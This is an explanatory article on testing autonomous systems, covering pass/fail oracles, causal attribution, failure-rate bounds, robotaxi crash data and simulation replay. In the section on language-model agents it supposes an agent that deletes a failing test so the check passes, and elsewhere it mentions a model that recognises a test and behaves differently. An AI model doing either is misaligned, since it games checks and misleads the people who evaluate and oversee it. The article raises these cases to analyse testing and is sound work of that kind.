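# Black-box and white-box testing of autonomous systems: recording what a system did and explaining why it did it

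## What separates black-box from white-box testing, and a verdict from a cause?

A black-box tester works only with a system's inputs and outward behavior. A white-box tester also uses what is inside the system: its code, its internal states, the numerical weights of a neural network, or the training data. Programmers developed both approaches for ordinary software, and engineers now apply them to autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, drones and AI agents, which carry out a task without a person controlling each step. These tests commonly end in a verdict of pass or fail. Finding the cause of the system's behavior is a separate and usually harder job.

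A set of night-time braking trials in the United States illustrates the difference. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips at the joints. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. Some of these cars braked, but not enough to avoid a collision. With the mannequin in black under the dimmer street lighting, the Mazda lost an average of 31% of its speed.

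The strips help human drivers recognise a moving person at night. Yet the Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all for a mannequin wearing them, although both slowed for plain black clothing in some conditions. Kidd and Spivey write that "it is unclear why" and suggest that the software may have registered a broken-up shape instead of a whole human form. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the trials, concluded in the news release *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that some carmakers need to "tweak" their systems. The trials do not show whether the problem lies in the camera, the software that recognises pedestrians, or the rule for when to brake.

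### Runs, verdicts and attributions

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence is one way for the machine to do it. Emergency braking is a narrow case of autonomy, since a person drives the car and the machine briefly takes over one task.

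The *system under test* is the vehicle, robot or AI agent whose behaviour a tester examines. A *run* is one execution of that system from start to end, together with everything recorded about it. One approach to the mannequin is a run, as is one flight of a drone. The instruments determine how much a run contains. Kidd and Spivey measured speed, acceleration and position with GPS and an inertial sensor, and filmed the road ahead and the instrument panel, all from outside the braking software.

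A *verdict* is the pass or fail result of a run. To reach one, a tester needs an *oracle*, a rule or procedure that turns the recorded run into a verdict. A simple oracle for the braking trials is that a run is a fail if the car lost less than 100% of its speed before reaching the mannequin, since that means the car hit it. Applying the rule also requires *ground truth*, the actual facts of the run, measured independently of the system under test. Here that includes where the mannequin stood and what it wore.

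*Attribution* identifies the component, step, input or training influence that caused a behaviour. The observation that the Mazda hit the mannequin supports a verdict. The claim that it did so because its software did not classify the shape as a pedestrian is an attribution, which could be false even if the verdict is correct.

### From sensor to action

To attribute a behaviour, an investigator needs to know roughly where things can go wrong. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) describes a machine's decision in three steps: perceive, reason and select. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Adding the hardware at either end makes a sequence of five, which for a car approaching a pedestrian would run roughly as follows.

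1. **Sense.** Cameras and radar turn light and radio echoes into signals.
2. **Perceive.** Software turns the signals into statements about things: there is an object 20 metres ahead, and it is a person.
3. **Reason.** Software works out what follows, for example that the person will be in the car's lane in two seconds.
4. **Select.** Software picks a course of action, such as braking, warning the driver or carrying on.
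5. **Act.** The brakes engage.

The middle steps draw on a *world model*, the information the system holds about its surroundings and itself. IDA describes this as basically a database that the perceiving, reasoning and selecting functions can all use. It need not resemble anything a person would have in mind when looking at the same road.

Sparrow and colleagues prefer "select" to "decide" for the fourth step because a machine makes decisions in the earlier steps too. Where a person sees a dog, a machine needs a designed or trained procedure to determine whether a signal indicates an object, what kind of object it is, and how many there are. Any of these steps can go wrong, and a car that fails to brake looks much the same to a bystander whether it missed the pedestrian, misjudged her path or gave stopping too low a priority. The sensor may also have failed before any software ran. The five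 steps are a simplification, and the IDA paper acknowledges that some AI techniques don't cleanly separate perceiving, reasoning and selecting, but the steps are still useful for listing the possible causes of a failure.

### What the tester can see

The phrase "black box" spread from wartime radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where engineers housed amplifiers and receivers in black-speckled cases and treated each as a unit with known inputs and outputs. W. Ross Ashby generalized the idea in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where Black Box theory covers systems that cannot be fully observed directly.

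Black-box and white-box testing are two methods of designing software tests. *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, Sandler and Badgett, 3rd edition, 2011) explains them with a small program that reads three numbers as the sides of a triangle and reports whether the triangle is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. A black-box tester derives test cases solely from the specification, without considering how the program works. Suppose a programmer has left in a special check that labels the triangle 3842, 3842, 3842 as scalene. Correct answers on other equilateral triangles would not reveal the check, and the only sure way to find it from outside is to try every possible input. A white-box tester reads the program's logic to design cases that exercise it, and so can see the check in the code.

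*Grey-box* testing falls between the two. The tester has partial knowledge, such as the design documents and some logs but not the code. Much real testing is grey-box, often for commercial reasons. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, reports that proprietary concerns had already turned several otherwise transparent military systems into black boxes for their testers.

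"Black box" also has a second meaning. The Department of Defense guidebook applies it to machine-learning components whose reasoning is obscure to everyone, because they rely on patterns learned from training data that nobody wrote down. Its example is a vision component that might trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. A tester with access to every weight in that network would be doing white-box testing, but might still be unable to work out the rule from the weights.

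### What the tester wants to know

A tester's access to a system and the question the tester asks about it vary independently, so black-box testing can also look for explanations and white-box testing can also produce verdicts.

| | Did the system pass? | Why did it behave that way? |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside access only** | Search a simulator for situations in which an aircraft collision-avoidance system fails | Change only the mannequin's clothing and compare how the car brakes |
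| **Inside access** | Check mathematically whether a small neural network can ever break a stated rule | Record what the software perceived, inferred and selected, and trace the error to a step |

The top-left case comes from a review of safety-validation methods by the Stanford AI Lab. Researchers looked for failures of a collision-avoidance system without seeing the simulator's internal state. They could influence events only through the seed of the simulator's random-number generator, and an algorithm learned which seeds led towards failure. The lab says this method suits organisations that do not want to reveal how their system works. It produces examples of failure, which engineers must then interpret.

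Mathematical verification, at the bottom left, uses complete knowledge of a network's structure and weights but still gives a yes-or-no answer. It can provide high confidence, but according to the Stanford review it does not scale to the large networks used in practice.

Kidd and Spivey's trials supply verdicts, but they also belong at the top right. The Honda slowed for a mannequin in black under street lighting but never for one in black with strips. This is decent evidence that the strips made the difference, and the testers obtained it without examining the car's internal workings. The evidence is limited because they ran at most three trials per condition and did no statistical inference. More trials would strengthen the evidence for a link between strips and braking, but they would not establish whether the strips disturbed the camera image, the recognition of a person or some later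 step.

For the remaining cell, the guidebook recommends *cognitive instrumentation*, built-in recording of what the system perceived, inferred and chose. The guidebook says these recordings can give insight into why a system acted as it did, but warns that they may not be enough to make the behaviour of AI components understandable.

Two testers may both ask for access to a system's internals but want it for different purposes. In classical software testing the purpose is coverage, which means executing as much of the code as possible so that fewer errors stay hidden. Myers, Sandler and Badgett show that full coverage is impractical even for a small program. Their example has 10 to 20 statements, with a loop that repeats up to 20 times and five routes through the loop body. It has 5²⁰ + 5¹⁹ + … + 5¹ possible paths, or about 100 trillion, and testing one every five minutes would take around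 a billion years. Even if every path were tested, the program could still do the wrong thing. If a programmer was asked for a routine that sorts numbers in ascending order and wrote one that sorts them in descending order, every path may execute without a fault.

In a footnote to their 2018 paper, Sparrow and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of white-box testing. White-box testing seeks visibility to make coverage more exhaustive, but they believe exhaustive coverage is infeasible for advanced autonomous systems. They want visibility that supports an assessment when coverage will remain incomplete. Its main use is diagnosis, because developers must be able to "allocate blame" for an unwanted behaviour before they know what to repair. This seems right, and it means that a high code-coverage figure is no evidence that anyone can explain what the system does.

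### Two senses of "why"

Someone who asks "Why did the car not brake?" may want the *run-level cause*, which is what in that particular run produced the behavior, or the *design-level cause*, which is what in the system's design or training disposed it to behave that way in such a situation.

The IDA paper gives an example from 2018, when Tesla cars in the semi-autonomous Autopilot mode had twice hit the back of a stationary fire truck at 60 mph. Federal investigators had not finished, so Sparrow and colleagues reasoned from press reports and from how car radar generally behaves. On their reading, the run-level cause would be that the software disregarded the radar return from the truck. The design-level cause would be a deliberate trade-off. Radar on a moving car produces many false alarms from stationary objects, and a car that braked for all of them would be dangerous, so the designers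 had the software ignore such returns and relied on the driver to avoid stationary obstacles. An engineer who knew only the run-level cause might look for a bug, when the system had probably worked as intended.

The mannequin trials raise the same pair of questions. If the run-level cause was that the software failed to recognise a person behind the strips, someone still has to explain why it was so easily thrown off. One possibility, according to Kidd and Spivey, is that carmakers design narrowly for the standard figure because testing organisations around the world use mannequins built to set requirements.

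In practice, the run-level question tends to come first. Sparrow and colleagues propose that investigators locate the faulty step before asking whether the fault lies in the code, the choice of algorithm, the training data, the human-machine interface or the training of the operator. But locating the step does not show where the fault lies. Porter and colleagues point out that no decision strategy succeeds everywhere, so an unexpected failure may be a rare bad outcome of a good policy or the predictable outcome of a bad one. Likewise, a success may come from a brilliant decision or from a blunder that happened to work. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the system behaves across many situations, which even a perfect account of one run would not contain.

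### Who needs to know

The same applies to aircraft. Porter and colleagues imagine a test in which American F-35s play the enemy and an autonomous fighter takes no offensive action against them. An oracle that requires an attack returns a fail. But the fighter may have correctly identified the F-35s as friendly, and if so, a commander would want the same behaviour in war.

The same questions apply to a *language-model agent*, a language model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Its inputs are mostly text, so it "perceives" by reading instructions, files and the results of earlier commands, and it acts by sending messages and running commands. Suppose such an agent is asked to repair a program and deletes the failing test. An oracle that counts failing tests returns a pass. A reviewer who notices the deletion will want to know whether it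 resulted from an ambiguous instruction, an error several steps earlier, or a habit the model acquired in training.

How much explanation is enough depends on who needs it. Developers need the design-level cause because they can change the design. Accident investigators start from a single run and work back to the design choices behind it. Operators and ordinary users mostly want to know when they can rely on the machine. Certifiers have to judge situations that nobody has tested. Porter and colleagues argue that this requires understanding how the system makes its decisions, because otherwise testers cannot infer from the runs they have seen how the system will behave in others.

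## What can a record of passes and failures establish?

A tester with no access to a system's internals can show that the system failed in a particular situation, and how badly. With enough runs, the tester can also set an upper bound on its failure rate in situations of that kind. Both results depend on how the tester judges each run.

### From a requirement to a verdict

Suppose a delivery robot must keep a safe distance from pedestrians. Testers must choose a quantity to measure, such as the gap between the robot's shell and the nearest person, and a threshold, such as 2 m. The oracle is then the rule that a run passes if the gap stays above 2 m throughout. Both choices affect the verdict. Measuring from the robot's centre instead of its shell could turn a fail into a pass, and the rule would pass a robot that kept clear of people by swerving into traffic. The Department of Defense guidebook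 identifies requirements that are too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable as difficulties in testing autonomous systems.

Sometimes no threshold works, and the oracle has to be a person. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) met this problem in *Rise of the machines*, which compares the crashes of driverless cars with those of human drivers for IIHS. Until 2025, federal rules made companies report any physical contact involving a driverless car. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report those. So the researchers read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They treated an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then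 left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

The 1,692 records described 977 separate incidents. Removing events on private property, manual driving and non-crashes such as running over small debris left 736, of which only 22% were judged worth a police report. Stricter or looser criteria would have changed the crash rate even though the cars drove the same way.

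### Grading a run

If a robot must stay more than 2 m from pedestrians, a pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a robot that came within 2.1 m of one as for a robot that never came within 12 m. Testers who want to keep that difference can state the requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for describing quantities that change over time. Requirements are built from inequalities, such as "distance minus 2 is greater than 0", which can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The terms "always", "eventually" and "until" specify when the inequalities must hold.

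The *robustness* of a run is a number that measures how far the run was from the line between pass and fail. For the requirement "always more than 2 m away", it comes from the worst moment of the run:

robustness = minimum over time of (distance − 2)

A run scores +3 and passes if the robot's closest approach was 5 m, but scores −0.6 and fails if it was 1.4 m. For an "eventually" requirement, the score depends on the best moment instead of the worst. If a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds and gets as close as 4 feet, it scores +6.

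*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Either separation is enough, so the score at each instant is the larger of the two margins, and the score for the flight is the lowest of these. If at the worst instant the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet apart vertically, the margins are 450 − 500 = −50 and 80 − 100 = −20, and the flight scores −20.

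A flight that scores −20 was not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores −10, because the score mixes quantities of different sizes. Corso and colleagues note that a quantity with large values can dominate the result, and that rescaling it requires knowing its range beforehand.

### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n clean runs can exclude, at 95% confidence, every failure rate for which that chance is at most 5%:

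(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Excluding a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. When no run fails, the upper limit on a small failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, so excluding a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs. If one run fails, excluding a 1% rate takes 473 runs in total.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that the system's failure rate is below 1%. The procedure would wrongly clear a system with a failure rate of 1% or more at most one time in twenty. Small samples can rule out only high failure rates. Kidd and Spivey ran no more than three braking trials per condition, and three stops out of three would exclude only failure rates of 63% or higher.

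When failures are very rare, testing needs an enormous number of runs. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the nonprofit RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive. Their benchmark was the American rate for 2013, 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The table gives their results.

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
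|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures at all, that the rate is no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That the fleet's rate is 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row is much larger than the first because estimating a failure rate requires observing failures. Estimating a death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

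### What robotaxis have since shown

Google's project became Waymo, which now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way up to June 2026. That is more than any figure in the injury and crash columns of the table, and almost equal to the 275 million for deaths. By the company's count, its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% lower. Their rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 95% lower by the same count.

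Independent researchers have found similar results on a smaller sample. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to the company's own figure. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but on a small sample.

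This is strong evidence that these cars crash less often than the average driver on the streets they serve, but weaker evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for their study period. At the American average, however, 50 million miles would produce only about half a death, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would more likely than not have had none. Even over 271 million miles, the expected number is about three, so a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is below the average.

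The average driver is also an easy benchmark to beat. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison may not show how the cars compare with an attentive driver. Waymo defends the benchmark by saying it measures the cars' effect on the roads as they are now, and adds that nobody records how many miles people drive while impaired.

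These miles don't overturn RAND's argument, which was about proof before release, because the good evidence came from cars already on the road. Waymo accumulated most of the miles while running a commercial service, and roughly 220 million of them after the end of 2024.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Waiting for failures is slow, so testers also search for them in simulation. Corso and colleagues describe a setup where the tester controls only disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other road users. The simulator runs the system under test against a sequence of disturbances and returns what happened.

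*Falsification* is the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system break its requirement. Random search is inefficient if failures are rare, but an algorithm can use a graded score, the robustness, to guide the search. It tries a sequence, computes the robustness and adjusts the disturbances to lower it. If a pedestrian who steps out after two seconds leaves a margin of 3 m, and one who steps out after three seconds leaves 1 m, the algorithm tries times near three seconds. It has found a failure once the robustness drops below zero.

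A search of this kind can produce failures that are not the system's fault, for example by having another car ram it from the side. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore looks for failures that are likely to happen. The tester supplies a model of how probable each disturbance is, and a learning algorithm receives a higher reward for bringing the system closer to failure and for using more probable disturbances.

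Ritchie Lee and colleagues tried this on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). Their algorithm used the random-seed method that the Stanford AI Lab later reviewed. It built a tree of possible encounters and searched more heavily in the branches that had led towards a near-collision. They ran it on encounters with one other aircraft and with several. It was better than plain random sampling at finding near mid-air collisions, and those it found were more probable. Engineers can start with these cases when deciding what to repair.

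A search algorithm looks for failures, so the number it finds doesn't show how often the system would fail in normal use. *Failure-probability estimation* corrects for this. In importance sampling, a common technique, testers make dangerous disturbances more frequent than in reality and then reduce the weight of each result to match. If sudden braking comes up 1,000 times as often in the simulation as on the road, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This can give an estimate for rare failures without billions of simulated miles. But the weights depend on the tester's assumptions about how common each disturbance is, and if sudden braking is really ten times as common as assumed, the estimate will be too low. The estimate also depends on the simulator's accuracy, which testers can check by replaying recorded events.

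### Why verdicts are cheaper than causes

None of these methods requires the developer to hand over code or network weights. A computer can apply a numerical oracle to millions of simulated runs overnight. Testers can also apply one requirement to rival products whose internals have nothing in common, as IIHS did with its three SUVs. Corso and colleagues note that black-box testing is often the only feasible option for large systems, because mathematical verification does not scale to them.

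Comparing systems requires common records. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise, another robotaxi company, and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company because neither publishes its driverless mileage. The work also doesn't scale when a person has to judge each result. Teoh and colleagues, who read every report themselves, call that method unsustainable as fleets grow.

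### Conditions that nobody sampled

The 299-run bound applies only to conditions like those in the sample. If all the runs took place in daylight, it sets no limit on the failure rate at night. The Waymo figures are limited in the same way. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in cities with little snow, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). TechSpot reports that Waymo has also recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, a fault that no amount of data from surface streets would have revealed.

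The usual remedy is to sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur. Sparrow and colleagues argue that this fails for autonomous systems because the proportions are likely to be unknown, even when no enemy is trying to create unusual situations. If an AI model recognised a test and behaved differently during it, the results would also be unrepresentative of its behaviour in use.

The runs also have to be independent. Unlike a thousand human drivers, who make different mistakes, a thousand cars running the same software can all make the same one. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training may fail in the same way, possibly at the same time, across a whole force. If a long clean record from many copies leaves out some common situation, it is therefore less reassuring than the formula implies.

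Testers have to sample conditions because there are too many to test them all. The Department of Defense guidebook lists some of the factors they would have to vary: temperature, cloud, rain, wind, sun angle, vegetation, obstacles, snow, pedestrians, wildlife, friendly vehicles and the actions of an adversary. It estimates that there are billions to trillions of possible combinations. Even 20 factors with only three settings each give about 3.5 billion.

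An autonomous system's next action depends on its memory and its mission as well as on what it senses, and engineers call the resulting growth in possibilities the *state-space explosion*. Sparrow and colleagues also describe the system's responses as highly nonlinear, meaning that a small change in the input can produce a large change in what the system does. Testers therefore can't rely on the situations they have tried to predict behaviour in similar ones, which makes the number of possibilities harder to manage. Sparrow and colleagues contrast this with anti-lock brakes, which traditional testing handles well because they apply fairly simple thresholds to an easily understood sensor.

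### Passing for the wrong reason

A system can also pass every test by following a rule that its designers would reject. The Department of Defense guidebook's hypothetical car, which stops for anything of a certain shade of red, would stop at every stop sign on an ordinary test route. It would pass the same tests as a car that recognised the signs properly, and 299 runs without a failure would give both cars the same bound. The two cars would behave differently at an advertisement in that shade, or at a stop sign too faded to match it.

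A black-box tester could expose the rule by showing the car a red poster, but would first have to suspect colour out of all the features that stop signs share. A record of passes gives no reason to suspect any of them. A search algorithm might find the failure by chance, but only if someone had built red objects other than stop signs into the simulator.

### Are good outcomes enough?

Some philosophers and engineers think that a good enough record makes explanation unnecessary for approval. The philosopher Alex John London defends this view with examples from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients improved justified prescribing both drugs. Plausible explanations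 of why a treatment ought to work, by contrast, have often misled medicine. London argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful measurement of results deserves more trust than a plausible explanation of them.

Driving examiners already judge learners in much this way, by watching them drive rather than by inspecting their brains. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a congressional subcommittee that a similar road test could show that an autonomous vehicle has basic driving skills, but not that it is safe. She also warned that waiting for nearly perfect machines would lead to more deaths, because human drivers would keep causing crashes in the meantime. If a fleet injures far fewer people than the drivers it replaces, keeping it off the road until someone can explain its decisions would lead to more injuries.

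Sparrow and colleagues take the opposite position on complex military systems. They argue that performance measures and black-box tests alone cannot establish that the machine's decisions are dependable, because testers can neither cover the state space nor sample it properly. They point to explosives, which the military fields only after analysts have put the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or even one in ten million. Nobody demonstrates this by testing, because under the zero-failure bound even one in a million would require about 3 million runs without a failure. Instead, the analysts build an argument from all the evidence they have. Sparrow and colleagues want the evidence for an autonomous system to include how it perceives, reasons and selects.

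The two sides disagree less than they appear to. London would restrict a medical AI system to the tasks on which someone has validated it, and so concedes that a good record on some tasks does not establish reliability on others. A clinical trial can enrol patients like those who will later take the drug, and a robotaxi company can keep driving in the city where it built its record. An army cannot rehearse a war against an opponent who is looking for its machines' weaknesses. The outcome argument is therefore persuasive for a robotaxi on streets where it has already driven millions of miles, but much less persuasive for a new climate, a substantially changed version of the software or a battlefield.

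Waymo decides whether a version of its software is safe enough to release using a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. After release, it uses crash statistics to check whether that process worked.

Even if a regulator were satisfied with the outcomes, the developer would still have problems to solve. Waymo cars have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Such behaviour can continue while the crash rate stays low. To stop cars from driving into flooded streets, for example, engineers have to find out whether a car failed to detect the water or detected it and judged the street passable.

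## How is a recorded run replayed in simulation, and what does a match show?

To find out why a car drove into a flooded street, engineers often start with a *replay*, which runs the recorded event again in simulation under the conditions measured at the time. They can pause the replay, slow it down and repeat it without damaging a car. Before they rely on it, they have to check that the simulated car behaves as the real one did.

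### Rebuilding the event

A replay starts from the run's log, which for a self-driving car typically holds timestamped records of the camera images, the distance readings from a laser scanner (lidar), the car's position and speed, and its steering, throttle and brake commands. The engineers also need the version of the software that drove the car, because a later update may have changed the behaviour they want to reproduce.

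Next, investigators measure the conditions. The date and time give the sun's position but not the cloud cover. Braking a test car on the same stretch of road shows how much friction the road has, and an anemometer measures the wind for a drone flight. Some of these values change quickly. A wet road can dry within an hour, so an investigator who arrives the next day has to estimate how slippery it was.

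The paths of other road users usually come from the car's own sensors, so the rebuilt scene can leave out whatever the software missed. Suppose the software failed to detect a pedestrian and the car did not brake. If engineers rebuild the scene from the software's list of detected objects, the simulated street will have no pedestrian. The simulated car will not brake either, and the replay will match the record for the wrong reason. To avoid this, engineers need ground truth from another source, such as a street camera or people who label the raw images by hand.

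The engineers then rebuild the scene. Many simulators use video-game engines, whose images differ noticeably from those of a real camera. A newer method, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as many soft-edged coloured blobs in three dimensions and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded ones. The computer can then render the street from positions the real car never occupied.

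*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to turn recorded drives into test scenes. Two driving systems, UniAD and VAD, received the real images and then the rebuilt images of the same moments. Their planned paths differed between the two sets by an average of 0.41 m for UniAD and 0.38 m for VAD. Object detection was affected more, with UniAD's score falling from 0.380 on real images to 0.265 on rebuilt ones, and VAD's from 0.202 to 0.170. A system can therefore plan nearly the same path on rebuilt images even when it detects objects noticeably less well.

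Some tests don't simulate images. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes a system for testing cooperating military drones. The system can feed simulated radio jamming and GPS errors to a drone in real flight. It is designed to insert simulated targets after the drone's target-recognition software has processed the sensor data, because generating realistic images during a flight would be too complex. Such a test can check how the drone responds to a target, but not whether it can recognise one.

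### Measuring the match

The most common measure of agreement is *trajectory error*, the distance between the simulated and recorded positions at the same moment. If d₁ to dₙ are these distances at n moments, then:

average displacement error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

If the simulated car is 0.1 m off after one second, 0.3 m after two and 0.8 m after three, its average error is 0.4 m and its final error is 0.8 m. Engineers also compare the timing of key events, such as when braking began, and check whether both runs get the same verdict. Matching verdicts can mislead when failures are rare. If 95 of 100 real runs passed, a simulator that passes every run matches 95% of the verdicts but reproduces none of the failures.

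Errors can also cancel out. A car's stopping distance is roughly

v·t + v²/(2μg)

where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes, μ the friction coefficient of the road and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 m/s, a car with a delay of 0.5 seconds on a road with friction 0.70 stops in 23.9 m. So does a car with a delay of 0.3 seconds on a road with friction 0.59. If the first is the real car and the second the simulated one, their stopping distances match although both the delay and the friction are wrong. Comparing when they began to brake would expose the error. So would a test at 30 m/s, where the stopping distances differ by about 6 m.

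For this reason, formal validation uses more than one event. Engineers first state what they will use the simulator for, what they will measure, and the largest error they will accept. They then adjust the model to fit one set of measured runs and compare it with other runs that they did not use to adjust it. The result applies only to the range of conditions in those runs.

Validation has to separate two kinds of error, which Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) call accuracy and precision in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. *Accuracy* is how close the simulator's average result is to the real value, and *precision* is how little its results vary across repeats of the same run. A simulator that always returns the same wrong stopping distance is precise but inaccurate. For tests in city traffic, Chance and colleagues accepted a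 variation of up to 1 cm in the position of a car or pedestrian. They reasoned that a limit of 1 m would be too loose to distinguish a collision from a near miss.

### When the simulated car leaves the recorded path

In an *open-loop* replay, engineers feed the recorded inputs to the software and compare its outputs with the log. The outputs don't affect later inputs, so if the software steers left, the next image still comes from the recorded drive straight ahead. Open-loop replay can check whether the software makes the same choice from the same input, but not how small errors build up.

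In a *closed-loop* replay, the software's commands move the simulated car, and the simulator computes what the car's sensors would pick up from the new position. A car that steers 10 cm further left receives a slightly different image, which may change its next command. This is closer to real driving, but the simulated car can leave its recorded path, while the simplest simulators keep all other road users on theirs.

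Suppose the log shows a car driving at a steady 10 m/s with a van 12 m behind it at the same speed. In the replay the car drives at 8 m/s, perhaps because the rebuilt image contains a shadow that the software treats as an obstacle. The replayed van stays at its recorded 10 m/s, closes the gap by 2 m every second and hits the car after six seconds. A real driver would have slowed down, so we can learn almost nothing about the car's software from the collision the simulator reports.

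Collisions that are not the tested system's fault are common when traffic is replayed. Li and colleagues ran four driving systems through the same 656 episodes twice, first with replayed traffic and then with vehicles that brake for an obstacle in their way. With replayed traffic, 195 episodes had a collision that was not the system's fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. With reacting traffic, only 9 episodes did. Collisions that were the system's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The four systems ranked in the same order both times, so replayed traffic may be good enough for comparing systems even where it leads to the wrong explanation for their crashes.

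The rebuilt images also get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. Li and colleagues measured how far the car could stray sideways before a system's own object detector lost more than a tenth of its performance, and found a limit of 3 m for UniAD and 2 m for VAD. They use such limits to mark each moment of a run as trusted or untrusted. With reacting traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened at trusted moments, and the other 36% may be partly due to poor images. *RECAST* (2026) also reports that one driving system's results in closed-loop tests changed when only the way the simulator drew the other vehicles changed.

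### Simulated drivers that react

Each reacting vehicle in AETHER follows a simple rule: it keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes, and later returns to its recorded timetable. Other simulators use neural networks that have learned driver behavior from recorded traffic.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six such learned models. It used 2,636 scenarios selected so that the test car departs from the log, by turning elsewhere, changing lane or changing speed, and the other vehicles have to respond. With replayed traffic, other vehicles caused an average of 0.98 collisions with the test car per scenario. The best learned model reduced this to 0.14, or about one avoidable collision in every seven scenarios, which is still far more than real drivers would cause.

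The same model caused only 0.01 collisions per scenario when it controlled the test car as well as the traffic. It could then coordinate all the vehicles, which it cannot do when the car's own software is driving. Learned vehicles also moved implausibly more often than recorded ones, with about 3% of the best model's accelerations beyond plausible limits, against 0.2% in the logs.

A model can imitate the log closely and still react poorly. Of the six models, MTR predicted recorded paths less accurately than CTG, with an average error of 2.5 m against 1.9 m, but MTR's vehicles caused 0.15 collisions per scenario and CTG's caused 0.62. Ordinary logs contain few examples of drivers responding to a car that does something unexpected, so a model can fit them well without learning how to respond.

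Other learned simulators generate video of the whole scene. *ReactDrive* (2026) reduced the error in other road users' final positions from an earlier model's 2.58 to 2.20 on recordings from Waymo, and from 1.48 to 1.22 on another dataset, nuPlan. These errors are distances within the image, not metres on the road, and they apply when the test car follows its recorded path. When the researchers made the car turn, brake or stop instead, they had no recording to check the other drivers' reactions against. They could still measure whether the car followed its new path and estimate how often it collided.

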